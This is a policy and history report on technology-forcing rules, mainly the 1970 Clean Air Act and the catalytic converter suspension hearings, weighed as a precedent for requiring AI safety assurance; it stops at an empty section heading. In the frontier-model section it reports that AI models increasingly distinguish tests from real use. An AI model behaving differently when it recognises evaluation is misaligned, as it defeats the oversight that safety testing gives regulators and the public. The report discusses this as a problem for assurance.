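# Technology-Forcing Regulation as a Precedent for Requiring AI Safety Assurance Beyond Current Science

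## What technology-forcing rules are and why AI safety is compared with them

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement to reach, by a set date, a level of performance that existing technology cannot deliver. The standard examples come from American car regulation. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous law of this type in US history. It required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by 90 percent, with equipment that did not yet exist. Some writers on artificial intelligence want a similar rule for developers of the most capable AI systems, who cannot at present show that those systems are safe. The rule would require them to show it, in the hope of prompting the missing research. Whether the older rules support that hope depends in part on exactly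 what they required, and people have used the phrase "technology-forcing" for rather different things.

### Forcing, following and "best available"

A technology-following rule, the opposite of a technology-forcing rule, requires only what somebody has already shown to work. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) describes an early Californian example for car exhaust. The state made pollution controls compulsory only after it had certified two devices that could reach a predetermined level at reasonable cost. It required two to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly.

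A "best available technology" rule is related but more ambitious. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes such rules for industrial wastewater. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency studies the plants in an industry, identifies the best technology the industry can afford, and sets a numerical limit at the level that technology achieves. Plants may meet the limit by any method.

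Suppose the factories in some industry release between 20 and 50 milligrams of a metal in every litre of waste water. A technology-following rule might set a limit of 30 milligrams that takes effect only once two suppliers have demonstrated filters that meet it at a reasonable price. Under a "best available technology" rule, the regulator would look at the cleanest factory, check that the others could afford its equipment, and set the limit at 20. A technology-forcing rule might set a limit of 2 milligrams, taking effect in six years, although no filter on the market gets below 20.

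Under these definitions, the "best available technology" rule still follows technology rather than forcing it, since at least one factory already complies on the day of adoption. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, argue that firms under such a rule have little incentive to innovate because they generally get no reward for developing something better. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, describes a "regulatory ratchet" that may even give firms a reason to hold back: if a firm invents a filter that reaches 10 milligrams, regulators may make that the firm's next limit.

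In practice, the term "technology forcing" covers rules that demand very different amounts of innovation. The IPCC gives a mild example, a refrigerator efficiency standard slightly beyond what is currently feasible that takes effect some years after it is announced. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define the strategy as mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet, but they don't specify how far beyond existing technology the standard must be. McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, points out that in the water pollution debates of the 1970s, to "force technology" at first meant making lagging factories install equipment that better ones already had. At the other extreme, he includes bans on products for which nobody has yet found a substitute. Counting the rules that only made lagging factories catch up gives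 technology forcing a longer list of successes, but those successes provide little evidence about whether a rule can produce new knowledge.

### The result, the date and the test

A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method, while a design standard, which economists often call a technology standard, prescribes the method, such as installing a particular filter. Lee and colleagues note that technology forcing can take either form. A regulator can require a level of performance that looks out of reach, or a particular technology that is still immature but that experts expect to succeed. They also cite Robert Leone's caution that a performance standard sometimes works as a design standard in practice, because the regulator based the required performance on one particular prototype.

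Lead time is the time between the adoption of a standard and the date on which it binds. For new motor vehicles, the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, 2023) allows whatever period EPA finds "necessary to permit the development and application of the requisite technology", with consideration of cost. For heavy trucks and buses, the statute (reproduced by FindLaw) says that a new standard cannot bind before the model year that begins four years after its adoption, and must then apply for at least three model years. Whether a standard is lawful also depends largely on lead time. MECA, the emission-control manufacturers' association, explains in *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* that EPA may choose a level nobody can reach at the time of adoption if it can make the case that firms could develop the technology given enough lead time. Lawyers treat this as a question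 of feasibility, meaning whether the regulator had good enough reason to believe that firms could meet the standard in time.

Lawmakers can prepare in several ways for the possibility that the required technology won't be ready by the deadline. A suspension delays the standard under conditions written into the law. A noncompliance penalty is a fee, set in advance, that lets a firm keep selling a product that misses the standard. Credits are tradable units that a firm earns by exceeding the standard and that another firm can buy to cover a shortfall, so a factory at 1 milligram could sell its surplus to a factory at 3. Each of these makes an over-optimistic deadline less damaging, but firms may also infer from it how the regulator will behave under pressure. If they expect the regulator to relax a standard that nobody meets, they have less reason to invest in meeting it, a problem known as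 regulatory hold-up.

A technology-forcing rule works only with an agreed measure, meaning a repeatable test, accepted by the regulator and firms, that shows whether a product has reached the required result. For waste water, EPA says a numeric limit is enforceable only if an approved test procedure exists. The federal law on vehicle safety, as the court quoted it in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, defines a safety standard as one that "provides objective criteria". Johnson, following the historian Lee Vinsel, defines a performance standard as a criterion plus a testing protocol. Vinsel's *Designing to the Test* examines whether and how carmakers absorbed such standards into their design routines. Firms can also cheat the test with a defeat device, a design that meets the standard during the official test but not in ordinary use.

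When numeric limits are infeasible under the Clean Water Act, EPA can instead require best management practices, such as schedules, maintenance procedures, and prohibitions on particular conduct. The regulator then checks what the firm does instead of what it discharges. This approach may be sensible, but it gives up the main advantage of a performance standard, which is that the regulator does not need to know how to solve the problem.

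### Frontier models and the assurance gap

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one today. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly, as a highly capable model that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because they wanted safety practices to apply before anyone knew whether a given model had such abilities. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

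AI safety assurance is evidence and argument good enough to justify confidence that an AI system will not cause severe harm. The idea comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how specialists in these industries work on establishing and communicating confidence that a system's risks are low enough. A model might be harmless without anyone being able to demonstrate it, and a rule that required assurance before release would still keep that model off the market.

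A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The main claim might be that a public chatbot will not enable a novice to make a chemical weapon. Narrower claims support it, and these rest on test results and reasons for thinking the results bear on the claims. British nuclear regulation has used safety cases formally since 1965. Feakins and colleagues criticize the versions now circulating for AI because they rely mostly on tests of a finished model, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. They also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method belongs to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves room for arguments specific to each system. This makes it awkward to require a safety case by a deadline, because two competent reviewers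 can disagree about the same one.

The assurance gap is the difference between the assurance that a rule or critic demands and what current methods can supply, so it can change as either changes. A rule that required only a fixed list of existing tests would leave no gap, while one that required confidence about how a model behaves in the world would leave a wide one. One reason is that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

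People who look at this gap readily compare AI with older industries. The AI Frontiers essay *Catalytic Regulation* laments that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and recommends positive incentives to speed up safety knowledge. A forum post, *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, calls for a "forcing function" of binding standards that a model must meet before release, but "forcing" there means overriding the competitive race between developers rather than producing new science. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, and adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Requiring developers to use existing methods is technology-following, however strict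 the penalty. The proposal examined in this report goes further because it relies on compulsion to bring new methods into existence.

A technology-forcing rule for AI safety would presumably take the form of a performance standard. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) explains why. Many AI safety practices are so new that prescribing specific ones would probably not reduce risk to an acceptable level, while developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and are best placed to improve those practices. The paper also predicts that market incentives will push developers to underinvest in safety. On this account, the industry is able to do the research but has too little reason to do it, which is the problem technology-forcing rules are meant to fix.

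### The argument in four premises

The case for requiring assurance beyond current science runs as follows.

1. Developers cannot now show that their most capable models are safe.
2. Past rules required what nobody could do at the time, and industry then did it.
3. AI is similar to those cases in the respects that mattered.
4. The assurance gap is therefore a reason to impose the duty, because the duty will produce the missing research.

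The last of these is a conclusion that includes a causal claim. Someone could accept the other three and still reject it, for instance because they think public funding would produce the research sooner.

Premise 1 is a matter for AI researchers, since it concerns what tests and safety cases can establish today and how quickly that is changing. The histories of car exhaust, airbags, diesel engines and electric cars are evidence about premise 2, which holds only if the required performance had been out of reach and firms reached it because of the rule. Showing that the rule was the cause requires a counterfactual, as Johnson notes, because the technology might have emerged without regulation. Patent counts help a little by showing whether inventive activity rose when standards tightened.

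Assessing premise 3 requires comparing conditions, especially what the regulator knew. Lee and colleagues hold that a regulator must understand the technologies it wants to force, or at least the technological pathways, and must also judge the industry's capacity to innovate. The evidence relevant to premise 4 is more general. It includes economic models of when firms believe a regulator's threat and statistical tests of the Porter hypothesis. The weak form of that hypothesis is that well-designed regulation induces innovation, the strong form is that it induces enough to repay the cost of compliance, and the narrow form is that flexible rules induce more. Court decisions also matter here, because a duty that judges strike down will not produce much research.

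### Missing product, missing route, missing measure

Premise 2 depends on the phrase "what nobody could do", which covers at least three situations. The waste-water example, with its limit of 2 milligrams, can illustrate all of them.

A suitable product may not exist yet. A chemist has brought the metal down to 2 milligrams in a laboratory, but no firm sells an affordable filter that does so for a year in a working factory. The remaining work is engineering and manufacturing. It may be expensive and may fail, but managers know roughly whom to hire and what to build, and a deadline gives them a reason to start.

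The route may be missing too. Here nobody knows a principle by which water could get that clean, and neither the firms nor the regulator can say when research will find one. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) make a similar distinction in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*. They write that regulation sometimes need only spread existing technologies, while in other cases the technology "may be lacking altogether" and regulation has to stimulate research and development. They also distinguish standards based on what health requires, on what existing technology can do, or on what a vigorous research effort could reach. A health-based standard can easily be set at a level that no known route can reach, since the amount of metal that harms a child doesn't depend on what chemists know. If the regulator then keeps the deadline, the rule operates as a ban until somebody discovers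 a route.

Alternatively, the measure may be missing. If no instrument can detect less than 5 milligrams, a factory at 4 and a factory at 1 produce the same reading, and the regulator cannot tell which of them complies. Engineers also cannot tell whether this month's filter works better than last month's, so a deadline can make them spend more without knowing where to spend it.

Lacking a way to measure a result does not imply lacking a way to achieve it, or the reverse. For example, chemists may be able to measure a metal to the microgram without knowing how to remove it, or they may have an excellent filter but no way to prove that it works.

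For AI, a missing product might be an evaluation method that works on small models but that nobody has yet made practical for the largest. The route would be missing if no one knew how to infer a model's ordinary behaviour from its behaviour in tests that it recognises as tests. The measure would be missing if developers and regulators had no shared way to decide when the evidence was good enough. These gaps are harder to separate than in the waste-water case, where the filter and the instrument are different objects, because an assurance duty requires the developer to deliver evidence about a model. A safety case satisfies the duty only if somebody can judge it, and supporters of the duty hope the research will produce, among other things, a reliable way to do so.

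## Car pollution rules before 1970 and the writing of the 90 percent target

In the early 1960s, California waited for exhaust controls to be invented before requiring any. Under its technology-following rule, a requirement took effect only once the state had certified two devices. Miller and Solomon write that, besides emissions, regulators considered a device's purchase and installation cost, its durability, how easily it could be kept reliable, and whether its manufacturer had the finances and stock to supply most cars.

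The rule gave a carmaker a reason to keep its own inventions secret. Any device it submitted counted toward the two certifications that would require the whole industry to install controls. Until there were two, even a company with a working design had no obligation to the state.

In March 1964 the major carmakers said they could not meet California's new exhaust standard until 1967. Three months later regulators certified four devices that met it, all from independent firms, so the requirement applied to 1966 models. In August the carmakers announced that they had developed engine modifications better than any of the four devices and could install them in time for 1966. Two months is very little time to develop a control system, and although the carmakers' engineers may have made unexpected progress, people began to ask whether the companies had been colluding.

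California got cleaner cars a year earlier than the industry had offered. But the carmakers used none of the four certified devices, so the independent firms, whose pressure had made the rule work, got no sales from it. Many of them left the field, complaining that the state's process was too unreliable to justify further investment.

### Houdry's converter and the antitrust suit

By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had already developed a rudimentary catalytic converter, according to the law professor Ann Carlson in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. The device is a canister in which a catalyst speeds up the reactions that turn pollutants into less harmful gases. In the 1930s Houdry had invented a process that made it much easier to turn crude oil into gasoline, which helped to spread the car, and he turned to exhaust when he realised what cars were doing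 to the air of Los Angeles. His converter could not work with leaded gasoline, then the ordinary fuel, and nobody had tested it in freezing cold or great heat, so by about 1960 it was promising but not yet ready to sell.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers' trade association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since as early as 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing, making and installing pollution controls, or in buying patents on them from outsiders. The companies settled that October. According to Miller and Solomon, the settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished technical or policy information about control devices, and from filing joint statements with any agency that could set emission standards. The settlement expired in 1982.

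Because the companies settled, no court decided whether they had agreed to hold back invention. If they had, some of the progress after 1970 came from ending that agreement, and a deadline might achieve less in an industry whose firms were already competing to solve the problem.

### Federal law before 1970

Congress first provided for national exhaust standards in 1965. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which ran the programme before EPA existed, lobbied for the version of the bill that left it more freedom over the standards and their timing, according to an account from the University of Delaware. HEW based the resulting standards, which took effect with 1968 models, on what was economically and technologically feasible (Greco, 1971, *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970*). A 1967 act stopped every state except California from setting its own standards for new cars.

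Enforcement was weak. HEW read the 1967 act as letting it test only prototypes submitted by manufacturers, not cars from the assembly line. When it checked vehicles on the road in November 1969, more than half failed the hydrocarbon or the carbon monoxide standard, and for one model more than 80 percent failed at least one test. In May 1970 the federal air pollution office had 971 staff, although officials had thought 1,900 were necessary, and HEW had never sought a fine under the act.

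Even John Gardner, the HEW secretary in charge, doubted the approach. He told a Senate hearing in 1967 that the state of the art had meandered along "until some sort of regulation took it by the hand", and he wanted standards that industry would have to reach for. EPA's *The Clean Air Act of 1970* attributes the deadlines in the 1970 law to inaction under the 1967 law.

Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the Senate's air pollution subcommittee, told the Senate that the 1967 act had worked less well than it should have, partly because Congress had not supplied the staff and money to enforce it (Congressional Record, 1970). Still, by 1970 the car standards had cut the permitted level of hydrocarbons, at least for prototypes, to about a fifth of what uncontrolled cars emitted.

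### Where the 90 percent came from

The 90 percent figure began as a health estimate. HEW had calculated how far emissions would have to fall from the level of cars without controls to make city air safe: 99 percent for hydrocarbons, 93.6 percent for nitrogen oxides and 92.5 percent for carbon monoxide. Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri gave this history in a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). HEW had produced the numbers to support a deal made at the White House in 1969, in which carmakers agreed to make large cuts by 1980 so that the air could meet health standards by 1990.

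Air pollution in some cities had reached several times the level HEW considered safe. HEW put the safe level of carbon monoxide at 9 parts per million over eight hours, and Chicago had recorded 44. For nitrogen dioxide, the safe level was 0.10 parts per million, and Los Angeles had recorded 0.69.

The statute uses a different baseline for its 90 percent reduction. For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, the U.S. Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less than the standards for 1970 models allowed. For nitrogen oxides, which had no federal standard in 1970, it required 1976 models to emit 90 percent less than the average that EPA would measure from uncontrolled 1971 cars. The table gives the limits in grams per mile, using figures that Greco reproduces.

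| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars, before 1968 | 14.6 | 116.3 | 4.0 |
| Standard for 1970 | 2.9 | 37.0 | none |
| HEW's proposal for 1975 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| HEW's proposal for 1980 | 0.25 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| The 1970 act | 0.29 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The figures in the last two rows are close. Congress in effect moved HEW's 1980 targets up to 1975 and 1976, and "90 percent" seems to have been a convenient way of writing them down. Compared with uncontrolled cars, the cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide was about 97 or 98 percent. The change of date mattered a good deal to the companies. General Motors had said publicly that it could meet the original 1975 proposal.

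Muskie wanted to move quickly because more than 100 million cars were already on the road, and he said it was almost impossible to clean one up once it had left the showroom. He told the Senate that under the existing timetable, the used cars on the road would not be clean until 1990. The bill would bring that forward to 1985.

### What the senators knew about feasibility

Muskie presented the bill on September 21, 1970. According to the Congressional Record, he said Congress's first responsibility was to establish what health required, even if that meant asking industry for "what seems to be impossible at the present time". He cited the Second World War aircraft programme and the moon landing as cases where industry had met such demands.

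Robert Griffin, a Republican from Michigan, home of the car industry, asked whether the technology existed. Muskie said it did not, and that if it had, the committee would have required it at once. Griffin then asked whether the committee had held hearings on how realistic the 1975 date was. Muskie answered that it had heard from the companies on the state of the art, but not on that date.

Griffin objected that senators were making a scientific judgment and setting it in "legislative concrete". He thought the goal was fine, but he wanted the HEW secretary or a panel of scientists and engineers to be able to adjust it as the technology developed. He also said that a major change could take 43 months to go from finished design to production. At that pace, designs for the new controls would have had to be ready by about mid-1971. Muskie replied that in 1967 the industry's own spokesman had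 put the time at about two years, and that the bill allowed two years for research and two more to prepare for mass production.

The committee did have some evidence that cars could meet the limits. Muskie said it had seen prototypes that already met the 1975 limits, and that students at Wayne State University had modified an ordinary engine whose emissions were still below those limits after a 3,600-mile race. He also quoted a letter in which Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, conceded that experimental laboratory cars could achieve remarkably low emissions.

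Griffin thought this misrepresented Cole, and had the whole letter printed the next day in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). Cole argued that building a clean car by hand is a different problem from making millions that stay clean for 50,000 miles, however their owners treat them. He wrote that General Motors did not know how to do the second by 1975. Carlson quotes Ford's warning that, with the technology of the day, it could not keep producing cars after January 1, 1975.

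Both sides were probably right, since Cole was saying that the product did not yet exist and Muskie had evidence of a way to develop it. The remaining engineering was difficult and expensive, but engineers could start it without first discovering a new principle. The 90 percent target was therefore a less extreme demand than Muskie's talk of the impossible suggests.

Supporters did not claim to know that the date was achievable. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said he supposed no one knew "whether they can make it or not", according to a newspaper article that Muskie had reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970). He argued that without fixed standards the companies would not make their maximum effort. Eagleton had told a federal official who asked for a "reasonable time" that he was trying to force the state of the art.

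All fifteen members of the committee had backed the bill, including the Tennessee Republican Howard Baker, and the Senate passed it 73 to 0. Time (1970) reported that Griffin made only a nominal protest before voting for the bill, but his questions on the floor were much sharper than that description suggests.

### The one-year suspension

Muskie and Cooper both said before the vote that if the industry failed to meet the standards, it could ask Congress to change the law. A company deciding how much to invest could infer that the deadline might move. The act also let a manufacturer ask EPA, from January 1972, to suspend the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide standards for one year and, from January 1973, to do the same for nitrogen oxides. EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days.

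EPA could grant the one-year delay only if it found that the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare; that the company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standard; that the company had established that the technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough; and that neither the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated otherwise. If EPA granted the delay, it had to set an interim standard at the strictest level that available technology could reach, taking cost into account.

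This provision had been the only point of disagreement in committee. Muskie and several others thought any delay was a policy decision for Congress alone. Cooper wanted companies to be able to go to court as a matter of due process, and they later won their extra year that way.

The National Academy of Sciences, an independent scientific body, was to study whether the standards were technologically feasible and report every six months from July 1971. EPA could compel companies to provide information and run tests for the study. This was a sensible way to supply the expertise that Griffin said Congress lacked, but the Academy still depended on the firms it was checking. At the 1972 hearing, Eagleton complained that the carmakers were basing their case on an Academy report that relied mainly on their own data.

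### The pollutant that Congress left out

Congress set no limit on particulates, the soot and other fine particles in exhaust, because, as the Senate committee wrote in its 1970 report, "no present measurement techniques exist" for setting such a standard. The committee expected none until 1972. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the report in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), a decision on later diesel rules.

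A percentage cut needs a starting figure, and Congress had none for nitrogen oxides or particulates. EPA could get the nitrogen oxide figure by measuring 1971 cars, but the committee had no accepted way to measure particulates. People evidently had rough estimates, since HEW had suggested particulate figures for 1975 and 1980, and Cole's letter assumed that the bill would require a 90 percent cut in particulates too. But there seems to have been no method reliable enough to hold a company to a limit.

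The committee expected the government to set a limit under its general powers once a method existed. By 1977 EPA had proposed only a smoke standard for heavy diesels, and Congress ordered it to regulate particulates from heavy vehicles. EPA set limits for diesel cars in 1980, starting with 1982 models, and the court upheld them.

The act's one deadline for measurement gave EPA 180 days to prescribe test methods for the other three pollutants, for which it could draw on tests that HEW already used. An engineer trying out a catalyst in 1971 could therefore measure emissions in grams per mile and compare them with the limit. The 90 percent target is evidence that a deadline can push firms to build a device when they can measure its results against the limit.

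The 1970 law isn't evidence that a deadline can produce a way to measure something, because Congress never tried that. The slow progress on particulates doesn't show that a deadline would have failed, either. In 1977 the Senate committee complained that EPA had not proposed a standard, not that nobody could measure soot. But a rule that made AI developers prove safety before anyone had agreed what counts as proof would require the kind of measurement that Congress decided to wait for, even in its most ambitious environmental law.

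## How the catalytic converter met the target late, 1971 to 1981

New American cars first had to meet the 1970 act's limit on hydrocarbons in the 1980 model year, five years late, and its limit on carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. Congress loosened the third limit, for nitrogen oxides, and the original figure did not apply nationwide until 1994. Carmakers met these limits mainly with the catalytic converter, which engineers had been studying for cars since the 1950s. How much the deadline contributed therefore depends on what the converter still lacked in 1971 and who supplied it.

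### Oxidation catalysts and the problem of lead

An engine never burns its fuel completely, so its exhaust contains hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. An oxidation catalyst finishes the burning in the exhaust pipe. A pump adds air to the exhaust, and the mixture flows over a surface coated with platinum or palladium, which speeds up the reactions that turn both pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Even a mediocre catalyst destroys about 80 percent of the carbon monoxide and half of the hydrocarbons, according to an EPA ruling reprinted in full in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

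The catalyst metal needs a support. General Motors chose a can full of small alumina pebbles, while Ford chose a monolith, a single honeycomb block of ceramic. Both bought from outside firms. Engelhard Industries led in monoliths, competing with Universal Oil Products, W. R. Grace and Matthey Bishop. Corning Glass Works and American Lava made ceramic supports, and Walker Manufacturing made the cans.

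Lead in gasoline was a serious obstacle. Refiners added it to raise the octane rating, but it poisons catalysts by settling on the metal and sealing it off from the exhaust. In 1957 the carmakers' joint research group judged oxidation catalysts the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. The group thought developing a catalyst that could survive lead was more practical than trying to remove the lead from the exhaust (Dexter 1979, *Case Study of the Innovation Process*).

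EPA dealt with the fuel instead, issuing rules in January 1973 to make fuel with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon available across the country by the time the 1975 models arrived. Refiners would need about 2 percent more petroleum to reach the same octane without lead. Chrysler thought this would add 4 cents to the price of a gallon, while a consultants' study that EPA found better documented put the production cost at under a quarter of a cent. Better converters would not have helped much if drivers could buy only leaded fuel, so the carmakers' deadline depended on a second rule for another industry.

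### What 500 test cars showed in 1972

In March 1972 General Motors told the Senate Committee on Public Works that it had the equivalent of 3,600 full-time staff working on emissions. It had tried more than 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers and driven 380 experimental cars a total of 2.4 million miles. It planned to spend $225 million that year, nearly twice what it had spent in 1970.

The company could already build individual cars that met the limits for less than 500 miles, but the law required 50,000. The catalysts that worked best when new tended to deteriorate fastest. Some promising ones lasted less than 5,000 miles even on clean fuel, and in some systems emissions more than tripled over the full 50,000 miles.

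EPA saw the rest of the industry's results in April, after Volvo, International Harvester and the three largest American carmakers asked for the one-year suspension the act allowed. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Judge Harold Leventhal (1973) later counted 384 test vehicles from thirteen vehicle manufacturers and 116 from makers of catalysts and other control devices. One of these 500 had met the limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. None had covered 50,000 miles with all the equipment any applicant planned to use in 1975. General Motors had run a few experimental systems that far, and all of them had failed.

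One in 500 should not be read as a success rate, because companies had used some of these cars to try out parts that turned out not to work and had tuned others to emit less nitrogen oxide than the 1975 rules required, which raised the other two pollutants. EPA also complained that companies had used different test procedures, had not always specified the fuel or oil, and had seldom repeated a test that gave an odd result. The single success is also weak evidence of durability.

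Engelhard and Ford argued in public about how converters should be tested. Engelhard said in 1972 that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, and later that year for the full 50,000. Ford, an Engelhard customer, replied that Engelhard had used lead-free gasoline and a special ash-free oil, neither of which drivers would be able to buy in 1975, and had not followed EPA's driving cycle. Both companies knew how to measure carbon monoxide, but they disagreed about the fuel, oil and driving conditions the measurement should represent. An official test procedure can settle most of that disagreement.

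The National Academy of Sciences had reported in January 1972 that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger companies might succeed under certain conditions. EPA refused the suspension in May because it judged that companies could probably finish the work in time. The American applicants went to court, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to EPA.

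### Progress by March 1973, and Honda's engine

By the time EPA held new hearings in March 1973, six General Motors cars had finished 50,000 miles. Three still met the limits and two more almost did, although the company had built them nearly a year earlier. Ernest Starkman, its vice president for environmental activities, testified, "We are on a very steep learning curve."

EPA's staff then estimated how many models would pass the official tests. They adjusted each company's results for known differences, such as fuel, and ran a quarter of a million calculations to allow for chance variation between cars and between tests. They were 95 percent confident that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits on at least 93 percent of its sales. The corresponding figures were 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent for American Motors and International Harvester, zero for Chrysler, and 66 percent for the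 whole industry.

All these companies faced the same deadline and could buy from the same suppliers, so differences in effort probably explain much of the gap between them. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as General Motors or Ford. It was smaller, but even per dollar of sales it had spent only about a third as much.

Honda had meanwhile met the limits without a catalyst. Its CVCC engine lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which ignited a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder, so less fuel escaped unburned. Every Honda that EPA tested passed easily. Honda reported that a Chevrolet Vega converted to the CVCC system also passed and used less fuel than before.

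William Ruckelshaus, EPA's administrator, accepted that this looked like the better technology. But he thought other manufacturers would need well over five years to change their production equipment, whereas they could attach a converter to their existing engines.

### The decision of April 11, 1973

Ruckelshaus considered three options. The first was to in effect require converters on every conventional 1975 car, either by refusing the suspension again or by setting national interim limits close to those California wanted. The second was to set looser limits that companies could meet by modifying their engines, which would give them another year to improve their catalysts. He chose the third, which was to require converters on a substantial share of 1975 cars so that every company would learn to make them before 1976.

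Manufacturing worried Ruckelshaus most. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and neither the carmakers nor their suppliers had much experience mass-producing them. Companies were already committing to factories and tools while engineers were still changing the design. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted warnings from the carmakers, who wanted a delay. But Walker and Grace, which would lose sales if there were a delay, gave similar warnings, and he put more weight on their evidence.

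The table shows the limits he was choosing between, in grams per mile. The figures differ from those Congress used in 1970 because EPA had adopted a new test procedure. The 1970 standards were equivalent to 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons and 34 of carbon monoxide under the new test, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). A 90 percent cut gives 0.41 and 3.4.

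| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal standard for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| California's standard for 1974 | 2.8 | 28 | 2.0 |
| Ford's proposal for California, 1975 | 1.2 | 17 | 2.0 |
| California's own proposal for 1975 | 0.9 | 17 | 1.5 |
| Limits due in 1975 without a suspension | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| EPA's decision for California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
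| EPA's decision for other states, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |

California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. The state needs federal permission, called a California waiver, to enforce stricter limits than the national ones. Ruckelshaus granted it a waiver for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. He thought the state's proposed carbon monoxide limit was too weak to guarantee that companies would use catalysts, so he imposed a stricter federal limit there. The limits for other states were about half the 1974 ones, and he expected most models to meet them without a converter.

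If he had instead set one national limit in between, companies with poor engine controls would have needed converters on most of their cars and the leaders on hardly any, so the least capable firms would have got most of the practice. Requiring converters in one state gave every manufacturer some experience across its whole range. California also had the worst smog and its own enforcement staff, and its main cities are far from other states, so fewer cars from elsewhere would drive there.

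Companies then used far more converters than the decision required. Chen and colleagues report that 85 percent of 1975 cars had one. Dexter writes that General Motors put them on all its cars, including small ones that could have passed without them. Companies did this mainly because converters saved fuel. They had met earlier limits by adjusting their engines in ways that wasted gasoline, and a converter let them tune the engines for efficiency again. Better mileage helped sell cars after the 1973 oil embargo. General Motors, which had the worst mileage of any American producer in 1974, also wanted to recover what it had spent on catalysts.

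So market incentives drove much of the converter's spread after 1973. But converters saved fuel only compared with cars that earlier pollution rules had made less efficient, so fuel savings would not have given anyone a reason to install them in 1965.

### How the hearings produced shared knowledge

The 1969 antitrust settlement had stopped the carmakers from sharing unpublished research on emission control. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that, as a result, "No one knew where current technology lay." He holds that EPA established the state of the art itself, through the assessments and hearings it conducted between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the standards. Jongmin Lee's *Engineering the Environment* (2013) also studies how the agency's engineers and scientists produced knowledge about pollution in this period.

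In the 1973 proceedings, EPA used subpoenas to obtain data from suppliers and from companies that had not asked for a suspension. On March 9 it sent manufacturers a draft of its proposed method for comparing their results. Technical staff from both sides met on March 17, the companies sent in written criticisms the following week, and EPA removed or changed many of the assumptions they disputed.

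The staff also checked what companies meant by failure. EPA compared five melted or cracked catalysts that Ford had counted as failures with fourteen undamaged ones and found no statistically significant difference in performance. Chrysler had submitted pictures of a badly melted catalyst that still removed 70 percent of hydrocarbons and 90 percent of carbon monoxide.

An Engelhard representative testified that Chrysler had refused to buy its catalysts partly because Engelhard had contradicted the carmakers at the 1972 hearings. EPA subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler documents and held two more days of hearings. Minutes in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works volume show that Chrysler's researchers treated Engelhard's monolith as "a standard of excellence", but Chrysler had signed with Universal Oil Products, whose monolith it had never tested on a vehicle. Ruckelshaus concluded that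 price, a difference of about $5 per car, was a dominant influence.

The act allowed a suspension only for companies that had made all good-faith efforts. Ruckelshaus found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met this condition. He explained that the opposite finding could force the company to close in 1975, greatly harming its employees and suppliers, and that he would need a very high degree of certainty before doing that. The penalty was so severe that it was very hard to use, even against the company that had apparently tried least.

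EPA's subpoenas and hearings let officials, and to a large extent competitors, find out which catalysts worked and which companies had weak excuses, but they did not produce a better catalyst. Officials and competitors could learn this because companies had already done the experiments and EPA could convert most of the results to one official test.

### The deadline moves again

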